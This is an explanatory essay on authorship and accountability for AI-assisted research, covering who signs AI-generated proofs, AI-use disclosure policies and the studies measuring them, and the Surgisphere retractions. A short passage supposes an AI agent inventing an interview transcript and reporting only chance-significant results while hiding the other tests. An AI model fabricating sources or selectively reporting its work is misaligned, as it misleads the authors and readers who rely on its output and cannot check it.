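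Whether a company or an AI system signs a paper sometimes makes little practical difference. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs within hours of each other that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, are not equal, settling a 1979 conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that both proofs were machine-checked. The theorem's truth does not depend on who signed the proofs, and a reader with questions would have ended up at one of the two companies either way.

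### A person who signs for the machine

In February 2026 four theoretical physicists posted a preprint with a fifth co-author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe Weil as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. OpenAI, in its announcement, described him as signing on behalf of the company. The byline named Weil rather than ChatGPT, though some people hailed the paper as the first to list an AI tool as an author.

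The difference between the two descriptions matters because a company can appoint somebody to speak for it, and a model can't. The company's representative can consent to publication, declare the company's interests and pass on questions to colleagues. If Weil stood in for ChatGPT, he was lending his name to contributions he may not have made or checked, which is close to what journals call guest authorship.

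This probably did not harm the preprint. The model had proposed a formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, that physicists had long assumed could not occur. Researchers at Harvard and Cambridge verified the formula, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Readers could ask the four physicists about the physics, and Weil was their contact at the company. On a paper without the physicists, a company representative's signature would satisfy a rule that every author must be human, but nobody in the byline would understand the result.

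### Experts who rework a proof and sign it

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two theoretical computer scientists, took on much more than a representative does. Their October 2026 paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years to argue that other problems are hard. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Researchers assumed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, but the paper's method takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. The second concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the paper lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

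An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Vassilevska Williams explained this history in a note on the write-up. They can therefore answer detailed questions about the argument and correct it, and their reputations would suffer if it failed.

Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to ensuring that the people who sign a paper have checked it. It is hard to simplify a proof without working out what each part does, and even harder to strengthen one. The byline is therefore evidence that two people understood the argument, which it would not be if they had signed unedited model output. The arrangement resembles the remedy that Resnik and colleagues suggest for finished AI work that has no eligible author.

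Credit is harder to assign. OpenAI's objection to human authorship applies to proofs that an AI system generated entirely, so it doesn't rule out a byline for people who improved one. But readers who see the two names and not the note could still assume that those two people came up with the central idea. Will Sawin of Princeton kept the contributions separate by publishing his own paper after OpenAI announced its unit distance result, which he improved by giving an explicit exponent for the bound. Fortnow admits that if the two papers ever merged, he would have no idea how to handle the authorship beyond listing Sawin and OpenAI.

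Relying on experts like these is difficult because there are few of them. Two specialists can rework a proof that overturns well-known assumptions in their own field, and they have good reason to. Specialists seem much less likely to do that for each of the 372 problems in the October release.

Fortnow's own rule for credit would leave many papers with an author less capable than the company that built the model. He thinks a model becomes a tool once it is released to the public, so an outsider who solves an open problem with a single prompt should disclose the model's role and sign alone. COPE's rules would hold that person fully accountable, though they might not understand the proof. The company's engineers might be able to work out what went wrong if the proof had an error, but they would have no obligation to the reader.

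### Venues that invite AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system to be the first author of each paper. Its organisers, led by James Zou at Stanford, also used AI systems as reviewers. Humans could be co-authors, and each submission had to state how much of the work the AI had done at each stage. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

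In one of the papers, on towing fees in San Francisco, a human co-author caught a mistake by the AI system listed as first author. The AI sped up calculations for Min Min Fong and her colleagues, but it kept giving the wrong date for when the city's fee waiver took effect. Fong found the error by going back to the original source. The date mattered because a study of a policy has to compare what happened before and after it.

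In March 2025 the startup Autoscience announced that papers by Carl, its AI research system, had passed peer review at workshops of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The review was double-blind, meaning that authors and referees do not know each other's identities. Autoscience's staff had approved steps in the research and helped with references and formatting. The company later withdrew the papers, saying that conferences needed time to write rules for AI authors.

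Some people took the acceptance of Carl's papers at a workshop as a sign that AI could do publishable research. Double-blind review hides authors' names so that a famous one can't sway the referees, but it also prevents referees from relying on an author's accountability. Carl's referees had to judge the papers, like any others, on the text and the reported experiments. A named author can check the work before submission and answer for it after publication, but has little influence on the review itself. Workshop acceptance is weak evidence that the results were right, because the bar is lower than at the main conference and referees seldom rerun experiments.

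The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who can answer questions | Who can correct the paper | Who can be penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone (OpenAI) | Staff whom the byline does not name | The company | The company, mainly through its reputation |
| AI system alone (Claude) | The model, unreliably; otherwise the developer | The developer | The developer, indirectly |
| Human signing on behalf of a company or model, with other authors (Weil) | The other authors; the representative can pass questions on | The human authors | The human authors |
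| Experts who rework the proof (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) | The experts, in detail | The experts | The experts |
| AI first author with human co-authors (Agents4Science) | The co-authors, for what they followed | The co-authors | The co-authors |
| AI system under anonymous review (Carl) | The developer | The developer | The developer, mainly through its reputation |

### Whether a company can answer better than a person

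Under several of these arrangements, a company is the accountable party. COPE's legal objection to AI authors doesn't apply to a company, which is a legal entity that people can sue. A company can also keep the prompts, logs and old versions of a model, which an outside scientist using the same model may never see. If an author dies or leaves research, the company may still have the records and someone who can read them.

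Checking also takes less work for a company. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, which OpenAI could produce in bulk because its models can write formal proofs. When checking takes so little work, even a modest risk that errors will be exposed could prompt a company to do it. That risk is real for famous results, since experts pored over the ten August papers within days, but it must be much lower for a minor theorem among hundreds.

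The harm from exposure is harder to compare. A scientist who signs a bad paper can lose a job, a grant or the trust of colleagues in a small field. A company could lose a great deal of money if scientists stopped trusting its models, but one bad proof is unlikely to cause that. The penalties that journals control would also barely affect it. A ban on publishing with the ACM could badly hurt a young computer scientist, but it would matter little to a company that publishes on its own website. Managers could discipline the employee who missed the error, but outsiders wouldn't know whether they had or who the employee was.

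Commercial interest also affects what a company announces and who it is willing to make accountable for the claim. The clearest case is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians overshadowed the news, and raised the question of whether researchers could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

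Two of those mathematicians were Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI offered him sole authorship during a contentious phone call. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck said the two sides discussed several options, including making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he felt a rival's employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own paper. TNW had not verified either account of the private conversations.

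Even by Bubeck's account, the company was deciding who should sign the proof partly based on who employed them. An outside mathematician who rewrote the proof might have become very well placed to answer questions about it, much like Alman and Vassilevska Williams. Working for Anthropic has no bearing on whether Alpöge could have done the same.

A company therefore seems better than a person at keeping records and repairing papers, but harder to question or penalise. OpenAI could partly make up for this by listing, alongside its own name, the employees who checked each proof, in a role like Fortnow's corresponding author. This would take little effort, and OpenAI could address Bubeck's worry about credit by stating that these employees checked the proof and did not discover it. A reader would then know whom to ask, but not whether that person had been given enough time to check the proof.

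## Disclosure of AI use

Journals that refuse to list a chatbot as an author usually still want authors to disclose whether they used one. An AI disclosure is a statement in the paper or submission form that names the tool and describes how the authors used it. Some readers want disclosure out of fairness, because they care who or what wrote a paper even if everything in it is correct. A disclosure can also help editors and referees verify the paper if it shows where the tool did work that should be checked. An honest disclosure may not help with this, for example if authors say they used ChatGPT but don't indicate which parts of the paper to check.

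### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE tells journals to ask about AI use when authors submit a paper. Authors who used AI should describe how they used it in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. At a minimum, they should name the tool and its purpose. Failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct in some circumstances.

It is less clear which uses of AI authors can leave out. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes AI spelling and grammar checks as generally acceptable and says editors should consider AI-generated content in context. It does not clearly say whether authors who used AI only to correct their grammar need to mention it. It also warns editors that some authors will not disclose AI use even when asked.

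The JAMA Network, a group of 13 medical journals, issued more exact rules in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors don't have to disclose grammar and spelling checks. They must disclose AI help with drafting, translation or literature searches in the acknowledgments, AI used in the research in the methods section, and AI used to draw a chart in the chart's legend. The acknowledgment must include the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. Authors must also confirm that they take full responsibility for what the software generated.

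Under these rules, authors may not use AI to generate references or to draft opinion pieces and letters to the editor, even if they disclose it. JAMA's editors had noticed more submissions with fabricated references and a surge of letters and opinion pieces, often from people with no expertise in the topic. PLOS Medicine (2026) also published an editorial on 2 December about changes to its publisher's policies on AI use and disclosure.

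De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, recommends that mathematicians say which model they used for which section, theorem or lemma, and whether they used it to explore ideas, prove a result or review a proof. He also recommends that authors who used no AI say so, and that those with funding or early access from an AI company disclose it. Maximilian Kaipel's *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX, generates a disclosure linked to the numbered lemmas and theorems in a paper.

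Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, thinks even this is too little. She argues that listing the lemmas a model proved gives the model credit but does not describe a method. Mathematicians never needed a methods section while they all worked in much the same way, but she thinks those who use AI now need one, and that it could easily fill a page. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would rather authors describe what the tools did, such as repairing a proof or searching for counterexamples, than advertise a particular product.

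Guo's preference conflicts with JAMA's requirement to disclose AI tools' names and version numbers. A version number could help readers later if someone discovers a fault in that version. But a referee deciding which part of a paper to examine will benefit more from knowing what the tool did.

### A weak disclosure and a useful one

Suppose a team uses the records of 4,200 hospital patients to test whether a blood pressure drug reduces readmissions. An AI model wrote the code that matched admissions to prescriptions and excluded some patients. It also drafted the discussion section. The team could write this:

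> We used ChatGPT to help analyze data and make the text easier to read. We reviewed the output and take full responsibility for it.

This names a tool and two purposes, so it seems to meet the ICMJE's minimum. A referee can do very little with it, other than write back and ask what "assist" means. The team could instead write this:

> An AI model wrote the code that matched admissions to prescriptions and excluded patients with incomplete records. The supplement lists the model version, dates and prompts. One of us compared the matches with the original charts for 200 randomly chosen patients, found three wrong matches and corrected them. Nobody checked the exclusion rules separately. The model also drafted the discussion, which we all revised.

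Three errors in 200 is 1.5%, which suggests about 63 wrong matches among the 4,200 patients. The team corrected three, so about 60 probably remain. The referee can now ask the team to fix the matching code, rerun the analysis, and show whether the result holds under a different exclusion rule.

Almost all the useful information in the second version is in its description of the checks, which would be just as useful if a junior colleague had written the code. JAMA's rules require authors to verify AI output, but the items RheumNow lists for the statement do not include how they verified it. The referee also has to take the team's word that somebody opened 200 charts.

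Real disclosures of AI use are usually vague. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026), a preprint, examined 80 recent articles from journals with disclosure policies and found disclosures in 14. Eight of these were vague acknowledgements, five described the use in more detail, and only one documented the process well enough for a reader to reconstruct part of it. The sample was small and favoured articles that seemed likely to have involved AI, so it is better evidence of the quality of disclosures than of how common they are.

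### Five million papers

In the largest study of disclosure policies, He and Bu (2025) of Peking University examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. PNAS published the study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, in 2026. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose their use of AI for text, 27 banned that use, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on it that the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

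He and Bu estimated the amount of AI text from the adjectives in abstracts. Language models use some words much more often than people do, so a batch of abstracts that includes both kinds of writing should fall somewhere in between. If a word has frequency *h* in human writing and *m* in AI writing, its frequency in the batch should be

(1 − *α*) × *h* + *α* × *m*

where *α* is the AI share. To take made-up numbers, suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, the AI share is about 20%. He and Bu used all the adjectives together and chose the value of *α* that best fitted the observed frequencies, a method known as maximum likelihood estimation.

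He and Bu compared their results with those from three other methods. Two also relied on word frequencies and agreed closely with the main estimate (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The third, an online detector called ZeroGPT, agreed less well (0.66), though they could run it on only 30 abstracts per month.

AI text increased sharply from 2023, and it grew at about the same pace in journals with and without AI policies. Growth was faster in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language and in journals that publish mostly open-access papers, but having a policy made no significant difference within these groups either.

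This part of the study is weaker evidence against disclosure rules than the title suggests. Disclosure rules let authors use AI as long as they report it, so there's little reason to expect the rules to reduce AI writing. He and Bu make a similar point in their discussion, saying that preventing AI use is neither practical nor necessary.

He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers, including 75,172 published since 2023, for words such as "ChatGPT". They then used a language model to judge whether each passage disclosed help with writing rather than the use of AI in an experiment. They found 76 papers with a disclosure, about 0.1% of those published since 2023. In early 2023 the rate was only 0.01%. By the first quarter of 2025 it had reached 0.43%, but the estimated share of AI text was then about 40 times as high.

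He and Bu interpret the ratio as 40 papers with signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Their method works on groups of abstracts, so it can't identify the individual papers. It also can't distinguish abstracts written by a model from those where a model only polished the English, which some journals don't require authors to disclose. A search of published papers also misses disclosures made only in a cover letter or submission form. The gap is probably still very large, but 40 is a rough estimate.

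It is also hard to tell whether requiring disclosure increases it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy, but the statistical test that He and Bu describe compared growth in AI text instead. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies. About 70% of the journals had such a policy, so this is roughly the share we would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure and the two groups of journals contributed papers in proportion to their numbers. With only 76 cases, however, a moderate effect could easily be missed.

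The study has other limits, most of which He and Bu acknowledge. They recorded only whether a journal had a policy, so a strict rule counts the same as a vague one. They did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers submitted months earlier. The data also end in mid-2025 and may not reflect current habits, which change quickly.

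### What authors tell medical journals

In April 2024, BMJ Group began requiring submitting authors to answer questions about AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, counted the answers for 25,114 research manuscripts that BMJ Group journals received by November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%).

The JAMA Network has asked a similar question since August 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use for 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) extends the count to more than 105,000 manuscripts up to the end of October 2025 and reports a rate of 3.3%. The rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over that period.

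Both teams suspect that authors under-report AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their figure with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Most of the disclosures concerned language, so they would rarely help a referee find a faulty analysis. At BMJ Group, 87% of the authors who disclosed AI had used it to improve their writing, and nearly a third of them did not name the tool. In the longer JAMA Network count, about 14% of disclosures, or roughly one manuscript in 220, mentioned statistical models or other data analysis.

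Some disclosures also seem to get lost before publication. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025 and found that only 15 (0.2%) disclosed help with writing from a language model. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use for 4.1% of the manuscripts submitted to the same journal. The studies' periods and definitions differ, and the journal did not require disclosure for the first year and a half of the Wolfrath sample, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Editors may have rejected manuscripts with disclosures more often, or authors may have disclosed AI use on the submission form but not in the paper.

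Wolfrath and colleagues also ran each article through a commercial detector, which flagged 195 as containing AI-generated text. Only six of those included a disclosure. But the detector missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed using AI, and in some months before AI tools became popular it flagged up to 2.2% of articles, most of them probably by mistake. An editor could not safely use it to decide which authors had broken the rule.

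### Why mathematicians disclose more

In November 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. De Bie's count from September was somewhat lower. He read all 152 new preprints from one week in two areas of mathematics. Fifty-three disclosed that AI had helped with the mathematics, and eight that it had helped only with things like language or figures. Six said the authors had used no AI, and 85 had no statement.

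| Count | Papers | Where the disclosure appeared | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | Published text | 0.1% (0.43% in early 2025) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles, January 2022 to March 2025 | Published acknowledgments | 0.2% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | Answers at submission | 5.7% |
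| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | Answers at submission | 2.7% |
| De Bie | 152 preprints, September 2026 | Anywhere in the preprint | 40% |

Part of the difference must be timing. The medical counts end in October 2025 at the latest, when disclosure at the JAMA Network was rising, and AI systems became far better at mathematics during 2026. The type of use also differed, and leaving out a tool that proved a lemma is harder to excuse than leaving out one that corrected the prose. In De Bie's sample, mathematicians had used AI for the mathematics itself in 53 of the 61 papers that disclosed AI use, while medical authors mostly reported help with their English.

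Mathematicians may also risk less by disclosing AI use. A referee can check a proof line by line no matter who found it, but a referee of a clinical study usually has to trust that the researchers handled the data properly. Disclosing that AI did part of the work could weaken that trust. This is a guess that none of these studies tested.

The higher rate doesn't show that mathematicians are more honest. De Bie thinks his figure probably underestimates actual use. If half of all mathematicians disclose using AI for a paper, then most users disclose it if 60% use it, but nearly half of users don't if 90% use it.

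### Why authors say nothing

Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI and owns a company that edits and translates papers, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that the main reason he hears for not disclosing AI use is fear. Several editors and referees handle a paper, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. Staiman finds that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues'. His company gets more and more requests to remove the signs of AI from a text, so some authors are paying to hide what journals want them to report. His evidence comes from conversations with clients and trainees, not from a survey.

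Many authors also don't know which uses of AI they should disclose. One young researcher told Staiman that he leaves out AI when it does a task he could have done himself. By that rule, a statistician would never have to disclose AI-written statistics. Word processors and search engines also have AI built in, so people may use it without noticing. Some publishers ask for a lot of work, too. According to Staiman, the ACM's guidelines call for all the AI chats related to the research. Authors who find this excessive also know that journals rarely check, though undisclosed AI use can be grounds for retraction.

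Some missing disclosures may be easy to obtain. De Bie emailed the authors whose papers were in his sample and asked them to add a disclosure statement. By the time he wrote, he had received 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add one in their next revision. But asking clearly isn't always enough. BMJ Group asked every submitting author about AI use, and 94% disclosed no AI use.

In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, calls authors' reluctance to disclose AI use a lie and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. Earlier, He and Bu had described this reluctance as a cautious approach. Glynn also wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing". His position seems fair for authors who draft a paper with ChatGPT and then tell the journal they used no AI, but it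 is harsh on someone whose word processor rewrote a sentence.

Experiments suggest that the fear of being judged for disclosing AI use is reasonable. *The AI Disclosure Decision* summarises thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. In another study, which Turner (2026) cites in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped write it. Neither result is about referees judging scientific papers.

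The nearest evidence from real journals comes from the longer JAMA Network count, in which manuscripts that journals rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to include an AI disclosure than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Prejudice could explain this, but so could weaker papers relying more on AI. Authors from countries where English is not an official language also disclosed more often, and their papers may have fared worse for other reasons. A journal could separate these explanations by sending the same manuscript to different referees with and without the disclosure.

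### Whether journals should require disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures, and researchers to treat them as part of the research. He became convinced this was urgent while reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers in his pile, he judged at least 12 to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI.

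Half of the AI-generated submissions were easy to dismiss. The others took up referees' time, and one got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. One submission came from researchers who admitted they had never read it. They wanted to see whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees and planned to use the feedback to train their system.

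The SODA conference already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says that the policy was so vague that it was practically useless, that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and that only a few of those who disclosed honestly gave enough detail to help. He concludes that conferences need a more detailed rule, though he accepts that it would not solve everything.

His experience supports only part of that conclusion. More precise instructions would probably have improved honest authors' disclosures. They would have done much less about people who submit a paper they have not read, since those people couldn't accurately describe how it was produced and have no reason to try.

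Turner argues against mandatory disclosure, though he requires it of his own students. He says a disclosure does not help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions, and editors and referees have to examine the evidence and references anyway. Journals can't enforce the rule, because a detector can't reconstruct how somebody worked. Honest authors therefore have to explain themselves and attract suspicion that dishonest authors avoid by not disclosing. Turner also expects the rules to become outdated. A 1990s paper that disclosed the use of a spellchecker would look silly today, and a yes-or-no answer will convey very little once most writing involves some AI.

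Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require AI disclosures because, as its editor, Harlan Krumholz, explained in an editorial, authors are responsible for everything they publish, however they wrote it. They must still describe any AI they used to conduct the research in their methods section.

Neither side thinks authors should hide AI that did part of the research. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, defends disclosure on behalf of a medical publisher and recommends naming AI tools in the methods section like any other research instrument, which is close to what Krumholz wants. The two sides disagree mainly about help with writing. Turner seems right as far as verification goes, because a referee who learns that ChatGPT shortened a paragraph has nothing new to check.

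The line between editing language and changing content is harder to draw in mathematics, where the written proof is the result. A model that "improves the wording" of a proof can introduce a gap in it. De Bie similarly notes that "proofreading" can mean checking either the language or the mathematics. So it makes sense for Kretschmer to want more disclosure than the editor of a cardiology journal.

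### How well disclosure directs checking

Disclosures can guide referees only if the papers that need attention are the ones that disclose. He and Bu's figures suggest that this was far from true in medicine and most other fields in early 2025. If we treat their group estimate as a share of papers, their ratio implies that about 17.2% of papers contained AI text. Learning that a paper had no disclosure would have lowered that probability only to about 16.8%, so a missing disclosure was little evidence that a human had written the paper.

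The disclosure rate could rise a great deal, as it has in mathematics. But if referees use disclosures to decide which papers to examine more closely, authors who disclose will get the tougher reviews they feared. The more useful a disclosure is to referees, the more an author gains by leaving it out. Journals could promise not to reject papers for using AI, but they can't easily promise that referees will look no harder at an AI-written analysis.

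Disclosure might also affect authors. Perlis told MedPage Today that declaring AI use makes them consider, at least for a moment, that they are responsible for the whole article. That is plausible, but authors can consider their responsibility without checking the analysis, and the studies of disclosure rates did not measure whether authors who disclosed AI use had checked their work more.

Journals could avoid some of these problems by asking every author how they produced each main result and how somebody checked it. Authors would have to mention an AI model where it mattered, just as they would a student's work or an old piece of code. There would be no threshold of AI use to argue about, and answering wouldn't single out a paper for suspicion. Answering would take more work than ticking a box, and authors could still make up their answers.

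Attaching the code, data and prompts would make false answers riskier. Huiberts describes popso, an optimisation program that its developer built with AI and advertised as written from scratch. Benjamin Müller, who works on a rival program, pointed out that parts of popso came from two existing programs, and comments Claude left in the code showed that it had used them as a direct reference. Anyone who could read the code could find this out, whatever the developer disclosed.

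## What a named author has to check, and when they cannot

ICMJE asks authors to review AI output carefully, which might take a few minutes for a reference and months for a laboratory result. The table below breaks this review into tasks. The times are rough estimates for someone who already knows the field, and a difficult case could take far longer.

| Output | What to check | Skill and access needed | Rough time |
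|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The work exists, its details are right and it supports the sentence that cites it | Ability to read papers in the field; the full text | 2 minutes for existence, 10 to 15 more for support |
| Quotation | The wording, speaker and context match the original | The original document or recording | 5 minutes |
| Data | The records match their source, with none duplicated, lost or invented | Knowledge of the collection methods; the raw records and permission to see them | 3 minutes per sampled record; weeks for an audit at the source |
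| Code | It does what the methods section describes and gives the right answer on test cases | A programmer who understands the study; the code, data and software versions | 1 hour per 100 lines |
| Statistical result | The test suits the question, the data give the same number again, and the result survives other reasonable choices | A statistician; the data, the code and a record of every analysis tried | 2 hours |
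| Laboratory claim | The samples, controls and readings are sound, and a repeat of the key experiment agrees | A trained experimenter; notebooks, raw readings, materials and a laboratory | Days for the records, weeks or months for a repeat |
| Proof | Each step follows, and the definitions mean what the paper says they mean | A specialist in the area | Hours to months; less if there is a formal proof |

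Software can already do the quickest of these checks, which is whether a cited paper exists. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues built a program that checked 97.1 million references in medical papers. It left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it still requires some reading.

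Other checks fail when the AI agent produced both the output and the material the author compares it with. For example, if an agent invents an interview transcript and then quotes from it, the quotation will match the transcript. The author would need to check a recording or contact the supposed interviewee.

Statistical results have a similar problem. If an agent tests 240 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about 12 will look significant by chance. It could then write a paper reporting only those 12. An author who reran the code would get the same 12 results, and only the agent's logs would show the other 228 tests.

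### What an author needs in order to answer for a paper

To do these checks, an author needs access to the data and logs, the competence to judge them, and enough time. They also need the power to stop publication if something looks wrong.

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) warn in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that AI agents could leave researchers less skilled and produce knowledge that people can't verify or even understand. A scientist who stops writing statistical code will probably get worse at spotting mistakes in it. Yet Harvard's guidance for its researchers, the Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, calls for more careful review as agents become more capable and autonomous, because fluent output is easy to trust too much. It recommends treating the results of a fully autonomous study as leads to verify, not as findings to report.

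Formally, every author can stop publication, because the ICMJE requires each of them to approve the final version. In the Undark opinion piece *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist at Johns Hopkins, calls for a publicly named person to answer for each AI agent, with the right to pause or disable it without being penalised by their institution. Schiavi also wants the agent's actions to be traceable to that person. The piece is about agents that act in public, but a junior researcher who wants to hold back a paper needs the same protection from institutional penalties.

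Readers of a published paper can rarely tell whether its authors had what they needed to check the findings. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed 786 retracted clinical papers and found that only 38% stated what each author had contributed. Of the 608 based on newly collected data, 95% did not report how the data were collected and stored. The review had no comparison group of sound papers, which may omit these details just as often.

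### The Surgisphere papers

The best-known example of authors vouching for data they had not seen is a study The Lancet published on 22 May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It covered 96,032 hospital patients on six continents and linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to more deaths and more heart rhythm problems. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, and the British regulator told another trial to stop recruiting.

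The data came from Surgisphere, a small analytics company headed by Sapan Desai, one of the paper's four authors. Marshall (2020), in *Fixing chains of trust in health research*, points out that Desai alone had acquired the data, supposedly from 671 hospitals, and done the statistical analysis. The other three authors were academics.

Outside scientists soon found inconsistencies in the results. Desai's explanations did not satisfy the three academics, and they commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset and its client contracts, citing confidentiality, so the auditors withdrew. Thirteen days after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) retracted the paper, writing in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

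The New England Journal of Medicine retracted another Surgisphere paper at the same time. Its five authors explained in *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) that not all of them had been given access to the raw data. The Guardian found that hospitals Surgisphere listed as sources had never heard of the company.

Mario Malički, a researcher at Stanford, told The Hospitalist that the phrase "no longer vouch" suggests the authors could once have vouched for the data, when they had most likely taken it on trust. ACSH's *Eminence over Evidence* quotes an apology from Mandeep Mehra, the lead author of both papers, who said he "did not do enough" to make sure the data source was suitable.

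The three academics met the ICMJE's fourth condition and quickly got the questions about their work investigated, but the paper had already disrupted trials. Having named authors helped get the paper retracted, but it did not get the data checked before publication.

Marshall also notes that the weakness was visible in the contributions section, which showed that one person had handled all the data. An editor or referee could have asked about it. His proposed test for everyone involved in a paper is "Can I, or someone I trust, vouch for each aspect of the study?" This test would not have been enough here, because the academics seem to have trusted Desai. His more practical advice is to have a colleague check every analysis and to let referees see the data in confidence when privacy rules out publishing it.

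### Rules on access to data

The Lancet changed its rules after the retraction. Its declaration form now requires more than one author to have "directly accessed and verified the data", The Hospitalist reports. If a company and a university worked together, one of those authors must come from the university. Editors must also find a referee who knows the dataset and, if the dataset is very large, a data science expert.

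This would probably have stopped the first Surgisphere paper, if the authors had filled in the form honestly. At least one academic would have had to ask for the data, and Surgisphere would have had to produce it or refuse. But if a company had invented the records, a co-author who opened its spreadsheet might see nothing wrong, and would have to contact some of the hospitals to find out.

The ICMJE did not add a separate section on authors' access to data to its *Clinical Trials* guidance until January 2026. The section says that all authors should be able to review the data, and that when academics collaborate with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. It also says that agreements with sponsors should guarantee access, and that editors may ask which authors had it.

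The ICMJE's version is weaker than The Lancet's. It uses "should" throughout, and the academic author should have accessed the data but doesn't have to have verified it. It also appears in a section on clinical trials, which the ICMJE defines as studies that assign people to an intervention in advance. On a strict reading, the new rule wouldn't have covered Surgisphere's studies, which were observational, and it wouldn't cover an AI agent's analysis of existing hospital records.

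Journals can't easily enforce either version. Malički says many journals ask authors to tick a box guaranteeing their data but lack the resources to check. He thinks universities should guarantee the raw data, but knows of none that do. Harlan Krumholz, the cardiologist whose journal does not require AI disclosures, says "it boils down to trust" because no journal can audit a large private database.

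### Authors who contributed very little

Many papers also list honorary authors, who contributed too little to qualify. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, a review from April 2026, pooled surveys in the health sciences. After the ICMJE criteria were explained to them, 18% of researchers thought their paper had an honorary author, but applying the criteria to what co-authors had done raised the figure to 51%. Many researchers therefore seem to regard colleagues who fail the criteria as proper authors. The surveys were of low quality, so neither figure is precise.

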